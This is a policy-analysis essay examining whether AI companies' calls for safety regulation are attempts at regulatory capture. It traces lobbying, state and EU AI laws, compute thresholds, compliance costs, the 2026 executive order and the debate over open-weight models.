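Six days after the hearing, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international authority modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it. The authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how widely a company deployed a model. The three also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how much AI's capabilities grow each year, which is similar to what Altman and Brockman asked for in November 2026.

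The section on what the plan would not cover matters most for the capture claim. Companies and open-source projects could build models "below a significant capability threshold" without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits," which should reassure a libertarian who fears for start-ups. OpenAI also exempts its own products. It compares the risks of existing systems to those of other internet technologies and says that society's likely approaches to them seem appropriate. A progressive who worries about ChatGPT should still be concerned, because OpenAI was asking for strict rules on something it had not yet built.

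Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, endorsed Altman's call that same week in a blueprint called *Governing AI*. The company supported a new regulator for "the small number of AI models that are very advanced" and said it did not want the many others regulated. A licensed developer would notify the regulator before a large training run, look for dangerous capabilities, have internal and external experts test the model, and monitor it after release. Microsoft wanted to start with a compute threshold and soon replace it with one based on capabilities, because it expected better algorithms to make compute an unreliable measure.

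Microsoft also went further than OpenAI by proposing licenses for the data centers that test or run these models. Operators would have to meet cybersecurity and physical security standards. In sensitive cases, they would also have to check who was using a model, as banks must verify their customers. Microsoft rents out data centers, and it had built one in Iowa, with more than 10,000 advanced chips, for OpenAI's exclusive use. A smaller cloud company that wanted to host a leading model would need the same license as Microsoft.

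This request comes closest, of those made in 2023, to the entry controls that Stigler described. Microsoft did say that developers should have several licensed operators to choose from and could also run their own data centers. The idea also has a reasonable safety argument, since a government can find a giant data center much more easily than a piece of software. But the proposal would have required Microsoft's competitors to get licenses in a market where Microsoft was already strong.

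### Amodei's compulsory tests

*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), submitted to the same subcommittee for a hearing on 25 July, proposed a "testing and auditing regime" under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that specializes in measurement. New models would have to pass safety tests during development and again before release, as cars and airplanes do. The testimony did not ask for a license or a new agency, although in practice a test that a company must pass before selling a model is not very different from a license.

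Amodei did not mention an exemption for small companies. He first described the tests as being for "new and more powerful models," but then said Congress could go beyond the industry's voluntary commitments by "mandating these tests for all models." Taken literally, that would have been harder on small developers than anything Altman proposed, and it would also have been hard on Anthropic. Amodei wrote that strict standards might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development," and that this "may be a necessary outcome."

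His testimony also fits poorly with the distraction claim. He described in most detail the danger that within two or three years AI might help people carry out biological attacks. He thought existential risk was too abstract for legislators to approach directly, and suggested that they practice on more immediate dangers. The tests he had in mind could also cover bias, misinformation, privacy, child safety and copyright.

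### What OpenAI told European officials

Altman spent the following weeks touring world capitals and calling for global regulation. On 20 June, Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* that documents *TIME* had obtained from the European Commission showed OpenAI had been trying to soften parts of the AI Act.

The draft Act would have put strict requirements on "high-risk" AI, including human oversight and records of how a system worked. In a seven-page paper to officials, OpenAI argued that its general-purpose systems, such as GPT-3, should not count as high-risk in themselves. It opposed an amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if they produced text or images people might mistake for human work. It also wanted exceptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions for a person to review.

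OpenAI got much of this. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and gave the makers of large general models a shorter list of duties. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another campaign group, complained that OpenAI boasted of its safety measures but refused to let the law make them a minimum standard. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the goal of making AI safe.

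This episode does not clearly show that OpenAI said one thing in public and another in private, though people often cite it as proof. OpenAI sent its paper in September 2022, before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman's testimony. Its position was also fairly consistent, because in both years it wanted light rules for the systems it was selling, and its request for strict rules on future systems came later. Altman's tone did change in May 2023, when he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the threat.

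The European documents fit well with the view of critics, described by Bristow and colleagues, who think executives ask for rules on hypothetical systems to escape rules on existing ones. OpenAI did want both, although the documents do not show that it used the first request to obtain the second. The documents fit the libertarian version of the accusation badly, because OpenAI was asking for lighter treatment of general-purpose systems, which would have helped its competitors as well. Perrigo reports that Microsoft and Google also argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to a risky purpose rather than on those that build the general system. That would have moved the cost of those duties from a few very large companies to their customers, many of them smaller.

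### The fight over SB 1047

In 2024 California came close to regulating catastrophic risk from AI. State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued them. The bill required no license, which made it weaker in that respect than what Altman had requested the year before. Its cost threshold left out almost every start-up.

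OpenAI opposed the bill. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener in August that the federal government should handle AI risks that bear on national security, and that a state law could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Google and Meta also opposed the bill, as did Andreessen Horowitz and many other start-up investors. OpenAI did support another California bill that month, on labeling AI-generated content.

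In July, Anthropic instead offered to support SB 1047 if legislators removed a planned state agency and limited the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Legislators made several of the changes Anthropic wanted, which weakened the bill. In August, the company told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not fully endorse it. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, said California should probably pass the bill.

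Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected partly that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. The companies had asked for that kind of exemption in 2023 to spare small developers.

William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had both left OpenAI, complained that their former boss called for regulation but opposed it when there was an actual bill. Kwon's preference for federal law is a possible answer, since fifty different state laws on the same models could be a nuisance without making anyone safer. But Congress was not close to passing anything. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who had led the 2023 hearings, published an outline for a federal licensing body that September, but it did not become law. A company that opposes a state law because it wants a federal one is in practice choosing no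 law for as long as Congress fails to act.

### From a license to "disastrous"

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a hearing on how to beat China in AI. Fortune (2025) describes the audience as friendly and deferential, and reports that he stressed that ill-considered rules should not slow America's efforts. Senator Ted Cruz asked about a heavy-handed system, like the one he attributed to Europe, that would require government approval before release. Altman said it would be "disastrous."

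This is the clearest reversal in the record. In 2023 Altman had proposed both a license and tests that a model must pass before a company could deploy it. The change is somewhat smaller than it looks, because Cruz asked a leading question and Altman had already warned in 2023 against slowing American companies so much that China could overtake them. Altman had also wanted licenses only for systems much more powerful than those of 2023, but OpenAI's models had since become far more capable, which makes the reversal harder to defend. If licensing was to become necessary as AGI drew nearer, the case for it should have been stronger by 2025. The government had clearly changed by then, since President Trump had taken office promising to remove obstacles to AI.

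In March 2025 OpenAI also asked the White House for relief from state laws, proposing that federal law override them for companies that voluntarily worked with the federal government. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

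That November, in *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI again distinguished present systems from future ones. It wanted most developers, open-source models and nearly all uses of existing AI to face "minimal additional regulatory burdens," and it objected to a "50-state patchwork." It still favored an exemption for small developers, as it had in 2023, but no longer called for a licensing agency.

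### Leading the Future

In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman and other technology investors launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It started with commitments of more than $100 million and campaigned for a single national framework instead of separate state laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state AI safety bill.

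Meta funded its own super PACs. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI regulation. After Congress refused to block state AI laws, President Trump tried to do so by executive order, directing the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge them in court.

Leading the Future counts against the libertarian version of the capture claim. Two years after Marc Andreessen accused AI executives of wanting a cartel, his firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were paying for the same campaign against state regulation. If OpenAI's leaders had been counting on strict laws to get rid of competitors, Brockman would have had little reason to fund it. He gave the money himself, so his donations are not formally OpenAI's lobbying. A suspicious libertarian might also say that the campaign is meant to clear the way for a federal law written by incumbents.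 But it began by attacking the sponsor of a safety bill, so it seems an unlikely way to seek strict safety rules.

### The state laws that passed

California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It does not require them to pass a test before releasing a model. Anthropic endorsed the bill before Newsom signed it in September. OpenAI had urged Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. After the bill became law, OpenAI welcomed it as a step toward harmonized rules.

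New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. OpenAI expressed support for the act, even though its president was funding a campaign against the bill's sponsor. Anthropic also expressed support, and both companies said they still wanted federal legislation.

These laws were easier for companies to accept than SB 1047. The leading companies already published roughly the kind of safety plan that California now required, so they had to change little to comply. Their support is consistent with sincere concern, but also with West's suspicion that companies back modest rules to prevent bolder ones. The Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI's 2026 framework for federal law was vague about what would replace the state rules, so the framework does not remove that suspicion.

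The companies' appeals of 30 November 2026 for limits on advanced AI look like a return to what they asked for in 2023. They went further in one respect, because in 2023 Altman had left strict regulation for the distant future, and now the companies were describing models they already had or expected soon. But OpenAI had not stuck to its earlier requests. Brockman can support one federal law and oppose fifty state laws without contradicting himself. To show that he is serious about a federal limit, he would have to spend as heavily on supporting it as he has on stopping state laws.

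### Two studies of capture

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with experts on AI policy, most of them in the United States. The experts included a congressional staffer, academics, a grantmaker and think tank employees. The researchers asked them what regulatory capture would look like in American AI policy and how companies were trying to bring it about.

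Most of the experts worried that the industry would get weak rules or none. Some cited the European law, where companies had tried to widen an exemption for open-source models and raise the compute threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. Wei and colleagues contrast this worry with most public discussion of capture, which assumes that incumbents want too much regulation. They also question the sincerity of some accusations of capture by companies that would gain from being believed, and cite Andreessen as one example.

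The experts mostly described influence subtler than campaign donations. They mentioned agenda-setting, or shaping what policymakers consider, in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, and influence over academic research in 10. Agenda-setting could include drawing attention to extinction, so the study is consistent with the claim that extinction warnings are a distraction. But it does not measure whether any of these methods worked.

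Most of the experts did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn against claiming capture while the debate continues. The sample was small, but so was the field. The team did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time, so the study records what informed outsiders thought the companies wanted. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, before the fight over SB 1047. Later events support the experts' main fear, and their judgment is more credible because they gave it beforehand.

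In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) defined 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to "ethics washing," and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Researchers had collected 25 of the articles themselves. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

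In 49 of the 100 articles, Birhane and colleagues also found arguments that served to justify capture. The most common, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15, and appeals to the national interest, such as the race with other countries, came third. The eleven recurring arguments they list also include competitiveness, inconsistent rules and legislators' ignorance of technology. The risk that AI might cause a catastrophe is not on the list, even though the first batch of Reuters reports came from the months around the British summit of November 2023, when officials were talking about existential risk more than ever.

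That is a real problem for the view that warnings of extinction are the industry's main lobbying tool, but the study is not strong evidence. Two people read each article separately. They identified exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles, at least one in common in 44, and none in common in 35. They then settled on a final list by discussing their disagreements, so another team might not arrive at the same total of 249.

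The results also depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles the researchers had collected but only 3 percent of those from Reuters. The definition of capture is broad enough to include breaking or misreading copyright and privacy laws, which may be wrong without giving a company any control over its regulator. Some warnings of catastrophe could be hidden in the category for hyping technologies. The results describe how a set of news articles portrays the industry. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what it causes.

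### Which way the lobbying went

The companies made their strictest requests mostly in testimony and essays, while their recorded lobbying and political spending mostly favored lighter or fewer rules. This counts against Andreessen's libertarian version of the capture claim, in which incumbents work to obtain burdensome laws. The laws proposed in California would have burdened the largest companies most, and most of those companies fought the stricter one. The overall record better supports Gebru's progressive version, in which the companies want to escape binding rules.

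There is less evidence that the companies got their way by warning of catastrophe. OpenAI cited innovation and federal authority when it opposed SB 1047, and in 2025 Altman cited competition with China. A company could make those arguments without mentioning extinction, as Meta did. The warnings may still have helped indirectly by creating a reputation for candor, which is useful to a lobbyist. Blumenthal praised Altman at the 2023 hearing for being constructive about AI's pitfalls, but nobody has shown that such a reputation changed a law.

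The companies' positions also differ too much for a single motive to explain them. Meta has played down catastrophic risk and, consistent with that view, has mostly opposed rules aimed at it. OpenAI asked for a licensing agency, opposed a weaker law, opposed requiring approval before release, accepted two mild state laws and then asked for limits again. Anthropic has supported binding rules more often than the others, although it bargained for a softer version of SB 1047. On this record, the companies that warned most about catastrophe did not fight hardest against laws to prevent it.

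Some of the most important evidence may be missing, because companies also lobby in private meetings in Washington and Sacramento, and few documents from those meetings are public. The public knows about OpenAI's paper on the AI Act because *TIME* obtained it through a freedom of information request. According to figures that Wei and colleagues cite, the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States more than doubled in 2023, and industry hired 85 percent of them.

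## Whether safety rules would protect the largest companies

How a safety law would affect competition depends on who has to comply and what it costs them. The lobbying record doesn't show this, because a company can fight a law that would have protected it, and a sincere campaigner can write one that ruins start-ups.

### A fixed cost and three companies

Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $10 million a year for testers, lawyers, security staff and an outside auditor. The table shows the burden on three imaginary companies, first if the law applies to everyone and then if it exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

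| Annual revenue | Share of revenue, no exemption | Share of revenue, with exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 50% | 0% |
| $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $40 billion | 0.025% | 0.025% |

Without the exemption, the smallest company would probably close, or investors would never have funded it. Libertarian critics fear this outcome, and the arithmetic supports that fear. With the exemption, the smallest company pays nothing. The middle company still pays 1.7 percent of its revenue, about 67 times the share the biggest company pays, but a cost of that size rarely decides whether a business survives.

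Because of the exemption, a company that grows from $499 million to $501 million in revenue takes in $2 million more but pays $10 million more to comply. It might therefore hold back its sales or sell itself to a larger company that already complies. Legislators could avoid most of this by phasing the duties in.

In practice, only some costs are fixed. Every company has to learn what the law says, but a company that releases ten models has to test all ten. The table doesn't capture the effect of delay. A month's wait costs the biggest company far more in lost sales than it costs a start-up, but a start-up with only a month of cash left may run out of money.

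Privacy law offers some evidence. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) examines the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, which legislators passed quickly to prevent a stricter ballot initiative. The state's assessment predicted that small firms would bear a "disproportionately higher share of compliance costs." Dickinson says that industry groups lobbied to shape the bill rather than defeat it, and got definitions that suited them. He also grants that the law meaningfully expanded people's rights and that no one necessarily acted in bad faith.

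He cites a 2022 study of Google's app store, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, which found that Europe's privacy law drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the entry of new ones. Some of the apps that left may have been bad for users' privacy. But the law applies to businesses of almost every size, so its effects show what can happen when a rule has no real exemption for small ones.

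### Whom the AI laws cover

The three main laws on advanced AI differ a great deal on this point. Two already apply, and New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect in January 2027.

| Law | Who has the main duties | What they must do | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a plan for catastrophic risk and follow it, publish a report on each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
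| New York's RAISE Act | Developers above the same two thresholds | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Providers of such models, whatever their revenue, with extra duties generally starting at 10^25 operations | Document the model, summarize its training data and respect copyright; above the threshold, also test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

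The American laws require almost nothing of the $20 million company. In California, a developer below the revenue threshold still has to publish a basic report and disclose incidents if it trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, but a training run of that size costs tens of millions of dollars or more. David Sacks's worry about firms that make small custom models therefore doesn't apply to these two laws, though it could still apply to Amodei's later plan. The $600 million company has more reason to complain, though its duties are mostly to write and publish documents.

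Europe's rules come closer to the first column of the cost table, because a start-up that trains its own general-purpose model has duties no matter how little it earns. But the expensive duties begin at a scale few start-ups can afford. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that only fine-tunes someone else's model usually does not take on the original developer's obligations.

The penalties raise the opposite concern, that the California law is too lenient on large companies. For the company with $40 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum fine equals about 13 minutes of revenue, whereas Europe's could reach $1.2 billion. SB 53 also lets each developer write its own safety plan, which it must then follow. This helps newcomers, who don't have to copy an incumbent's methods, but it also gives large companies a reason to promise little. If the law favors incumbents,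 it does so mainly through this leniency, which is the progressive complaint.

### How strong models get under the threshold

Compute thresholds appealed to legislators partly because they seemed to separate the largest companies from the rest. Jared Kaplan, who oversees Anthropic's models as its chief science officer, published data on their progress in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

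*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Kaplan adding that many used "considerably less." The total includes the later stages of training, which California's law also counts. A commenter replied that "most" does not rule out the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more.

If any of Anthropic's models crossed the training-compute threshold in California's SB 53, the law covers the company, but it doesn't require Anthropic to publish a report on a new model that stays below the threshold. Some models below it were more capable than any before them. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and probably covers many of them.

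A compute threshold can favor companies with better algorithms. A company with excellent algorithms can train a strong model below the threshold, while a less efficient competitor crosses it with a weaker one. Legislators could lower the threshold to cover the leader, but they would then cover more of its struggling competitors too. That would protect an incumbent without anyone having lobbied for it. The revenue test in the American laws limits this effect. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

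Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* recommends using compute only to decide which models deserve a closer look, calling it "a screen, not a definition of risk." Officials can measure compute and developers can estimate it before training begins, but developers can also arrange their work to stay below a limit, or add dangerous abilities afterwards with little extra computation.

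Other triggers would affect competition differently. In *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*, the lawyer Andrew Lee (2026) describes three that a California policy report considered: the cost of developing a model, its performance on tests such as finding software flaws, and its number of commercial users. A trigger based on users would apply to established companies almost by definition. One based on performance would also cover a newcomer with a highly capable model, which is fair if the danger comes from what a model can do, but hard on the newcomer.

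Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies set their own limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Such limits would normally bind the leading company first. But Kaplan points out that the measure does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A regulator would also need data that companies rarely share.

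### Expertise that only the companies have

Even if a law has good thresholds, companies could still shape the rest of it. The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argued in *AI & Society* in 2025 that AI safety rules are especially open to capture and that the proposed safeguards are inadequate. Dickinson, citing Metcalf, lists three features that make an industry vulnerable: the technology changes quickly, companies know far more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

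R Street had already warned that legislators rely on the industry's experts. Dickinson adds that companies recommend what they already do as best practice, so a competitor with a different design or a smaller staff struggles to comply. Even an agency that hired good engineers would not know how each company adjusts its deployed models, because that knowledge stays inside the company.

This is a strong argument for expecting companies to pressure regulators, but it doesn't show what they will push for. A company with better information can use it to make a rule costly for others or meaningless for everyone. Metcalf's conclusion is also a prediction about a kind of rule, and his critics can cite the laws passed so far, which put their heaviest duties on the richest developers.

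In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) show how companies can use safety techniques to escape oversight. They borrow a distinction from legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 study of file-sharing networks, between designs that avoid existing law and efforts to change future law. End-to-end encryption, for example, protects users' messages but also spares a company the cost of answering demands for messages it cannot read. Google told European officials that privacy-protecting techniques would make it difficult to prove compliance with a draft requirement on training data. Other researchers have warned that developers could get around compute thresholds with federated learning, which trains a model across many separate devices.

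Safety tests belong to the second group. In 2023 OpenAI called the practice of evaluating AI risks "nascent," and in 2024 Amodei cited the "nascency" of the science as a reason not to write prescriptive laws too early. Yew and Judge argue that such language steers governments toward voluntary standards and makes the companies the authorities on whether their own products are safe.

Yew and Judge don't say that the techniques fail to protect anyone. The companies' point about testing was convenient for them, but it was also reasonable, because a statute that fixed particular tests in 2024 would have needed rewriting soon afterwards. Still, a company that says testing is too immature for binding law should want binding requirements to follow as testing improves. Yew and Judge describe how large companies escape rules, which does little to support the idea that those companies want heavy ones.

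### When AI does the paperwork

The $10 million in the example might fall. In *Toward Compliance Zero* (2025), Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm argues that AI will soon do most of the work of complying with regulation, at so little cost that opponents of a rule will no longer be able to object to the burden. He reasons that compliance is mostly simple legal work: reading long texts, keeping records, summarizing data and writing reports, all of which language models do well. He reviews the duties in the EU AI Act and finds that AI could partly or entirely handle each of them. Specialist firms would then sell the service cheaply to start-ups as well as large companies.

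If Ohm is right, the libertarian argument is much weaker. AI has also become considerably more capable since he wrote. But his narrow definition of compliance excludes the cost of changing what a company does, and he admits that AI cannot replace work that the law requires people to do together, such as board review or public consultation.

Much of the cost of a strict safety law would be of the kind he excludes. If $4 million of the $10 million went to paperwork and AI eliminated that cost, the company with $20 million in revenue would still pay $6 million, or 30 percent of its revenue, for security, outside testing and the like. His argument applies much better to SB 53, which mostly requires documents, than to a law that makes companies pass tests or wait before releasing a model. A start-up might also have to buy its automated compliance from one of the companies it hopes to compete with.

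Ohm responds to doubts about whether AI can do this work reliably by arguing that if it makes too many mistakes even for routine compliance, the case for regulating it is stronger. He may be right, but that would not reduce a start-up's legal costs.

### Permission without a statute

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created something close to a licensing regime in the United States without legislation from Congress. It set up a framework for sharing advanced models with the government before release. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* explains that a classified process determines which models the framework covers, and that the government may have access for up to 30 days. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly disclaims any mandatory license. The Congressional Research Service's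 *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that the order focuses on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.

Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models offline. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but in practice it cut off everyone. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the action was apparently triggered by a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Officials had not announced any test the models failed or threshold they crossed.

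OpenAI next introduced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, at the government's request, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. The administration allowed a broad release on 8 July. Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, that OpenAI had certainly noticed what happened to Anthropic, and that a program is voluntary "in name only" when the government punishes companies for refusing its requests. In his October 2026 Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner was still asking which models the framework covered and who was allowed to read it.

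The center is a progressive organization and a persistent critic of Trump, but the sequence of events supports its description. Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out in June that the order could not lawfully have created a mandatory permit without authority from Congress, and predicted that courts would quickly stop any attempt to impose one. The government used export law instead, and Anthropic got its models back through an agreement with officials rather than a court victory.

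The episode is evidence against the view that licensing protects incumbents. The first two companies to need permission were among the leaders of the industry, and their competitors could go on selling while they waited. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models, so it does not burden some of the leaders' cheapest competitors. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) found that by late June some in the industry were wishing for a return to Biden-style rules. That would be unlikely if incumbents had captured their regulator.

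A few months is too little time to show who will ultimately gain. OpenAI waited 12 days for its approval, and Altman can speak to the president in person. A start-up with a comparably strong model might wait longer, and might not employ anyone with the security clearance to discuss a classified benchmark. The leading companies could come to like the system once they have learned how it works.

The more immediate danger is favoritism, which need not benefit the largest companies. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who blocks one company's model while approving a competitor's in which his family has invested. *Transformer* found it hard to tell whether the administration acted against Anthropic out of concern for safety or to crush a company it disliked. From the other side of politics, the free-market James Madison Institute similarly warned that a regulatory choke point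 will become a "tool of political power" for later administrations, whatever its creators intended.

AI companies would not be the only ones lobbying a central regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that every group with something to fear from AI would do so. Lawyers or doctors, for instance, might lobby for a rule that a licensed human must review any AI output that competes with their work. The paper opposes central regulation, but it concedes that large technology companies have often turned existing rules to their advantage instead of seeking new barriers.

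### Rules that are harder to capture

The 2026 episode suggests that secrecy and discretion invite abuse more than strictness does. Under a strict law with public criteria, a start-up can see what it has to do and whether a larger competitor had to do the same. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

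In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether model weights count as speech, but that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections anyway. When American governments license speech, those protections are typically clear standards, quick decisions and prompt access to a judge. All three would also help a small developer if the licensing agency favored its established rivals.

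The effect of a safety rule also depends on which company must follow it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, use game theory to study a company that builds a general AI model and another that adapts it for a particular use. They find that badly designed minimum requirements can make AI less safe overall, because the builder invests less in safety and relies on what the law requires of the adapter. Better-designed rules can improve safety and leave both companies better off.

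This result comes from a theoretical model of incentives and does not measure the effects of any existing law. It is still a reason for caution about the division of duties that Microsoft and Google favored in Europe, because companies that apply AI know less about the underlying AI model than the company that built it.

Wei and colleagues recommend reducing regulators' dependence on the industry by building technical expertise in government and civil society, with funding that does not come from AI companies. They also want civil society groups to have more access to policymakers. These measures directly address part of Dickinson's problem. A well-paid government tester can run a dangerous-capability test without asking the developer how, but can't find out how the developer trained the model without its cooperation.

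No design can make a rule both easy to update and fully protected from lobbying. A threshold written into a statute is hard for companies to change once it has passed, but it goes out of date, as the 10^26 threshold seems to be doing. *Tech Policy Press* therefore recommends giving regulators authority to update their criteria as the technology changes, but each update gives companies another chance to lobby. A legislature could reduce that risk by allowing changes only through published rules that apply to every developer above the same threshold, and by barring the agency from exempting individual companies.

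## Whether safety arguments are a pretext against open-weight models

A revenue-based exemption can spare a start-up the cost of complying with a safety law, but it is less help to developers who give their models away. Most safety measures rely on the developer controlling its model after release, and nobody can recall published weights. Anyone who downloads them can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, usually for a tiny fraction of what it cost to build.

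Open weights also threaten companies that keep their weights private and sell access to their models, because any hosting firm can run a free model and charge little more than the cost of computing. A ban on open weights would therefore remove one source of danger and raise these companies' profits. An executive could support the ban out of fear of misuse or fear of competition, so we can't infer the motive from the support alone.

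### The Google memo

In early May 2023 a Google engineer's memo leaked under the title "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI." In business, a moat is whatever protects a company from competitors. The weights of Meta's LLaMA model had leaked two months earlier, and hobbyists were already adapting it for a few hundred dollars or less. The engineer argued that the hobbyists were cheaply solving problems that Google was spending millions on.

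Twelve days after the memo became public, Sam Altman asked the Senate to require licenses for AI. Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI published open models, remarked that licenses "are a kinda moat." The Conversation reported his remark in an article arguing that licensing would protect Google, OpenAI and Microsoft from small competitors.

The memo is good evidence that closed companies had a motive to restrict open models. It does little to show that they planned to, because it was one engineer's opinion, and he advised Google to work with open developers because he thought it could not beat them.

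That October, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction." Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. He thought independent scientists who warned of extinction were helping the three executives make their case, so his accusation assumes bad faith from only a few people.

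LeCun repeated the charge in November 2025, after Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude. He told an American senator that people were spreading dubious studies "so that open source models are regulated out of existence." Anthropic's report fits the accusation poorly because Claude is a closed model, and a company trying to show that only open models are dangerous would be unlikely to publicize the misuse of its own.

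Marc Andreessen's 2023 essay called for no regulatory barriers to open source. He later wrote that "restricting AI means restricting math, software, and chips," and Amodei responded by asking whether the brain isn't "just math" too (Fortune, 2024). Andreessen has a point about enforcement, since stopping people from copying a file requires intrusive controls, but the difficulty of controlling a model doesn't show that it is harmless.

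### What SB 1047 would have required

The fight over California's SB 1047 was partly about how the bill would affect developers of open-weight models. As introduced in February 2024, it required a developer to be able to shut down a covered model, including all copies and modified versions. Nobody could do that with a model that thousands of people had downloaded. Senator Wiener amended the bill to limit the requirement to copies the developer controlled, which largely removed this objection.

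Liability was harder to fix. The state could have sued a developer whose failure to take reasonable care led to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, even if someone else had modified the model first. An amendment in August shifted responsibility to anyone who spent more than $10 million retraining a model. Removing safeguards costs far less, so the original developer would still have had to guard against it.

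The bill would not have covered any open-weight model then available. Meta's largest, released that July, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, well under the threshold of 10^26. Small companies were exempt, but many built products on Meta's free models and feared that Meta would stop publishing them. The exemption could not protect them from that risk, which is the best reason to think the bill would have reduced competition.

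SB 1047 gave closed companies a good opportunity to use safety law against open models, if they had wanted to. OpenAI and Google opposed the bill alongside Meta, and Anthropic gave it tepid support after bargaining for weaker enforcement. According to Amodei, Anthropic also objected that the bill's exemption threshold was too low, which is hard to reconcile with trying to burden small competitors.

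### OpenAI changes sides

OpenAI's conduct in 2025 gives the pretext theory more support. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model that rivaled OpenAI's best and cost far less to use. In March OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek was "state-controlled" and proposed that the United States and its allies ban Chinese-made models that endangered privacy or security. A spokesperson then said the company did not want to restrict people's use of models such as DeepSeek, only to set conditions for countries buying American chips. The proposal might have hurt a competitor whatever its purpose, and it relied on fear of China and did not mention extinction.

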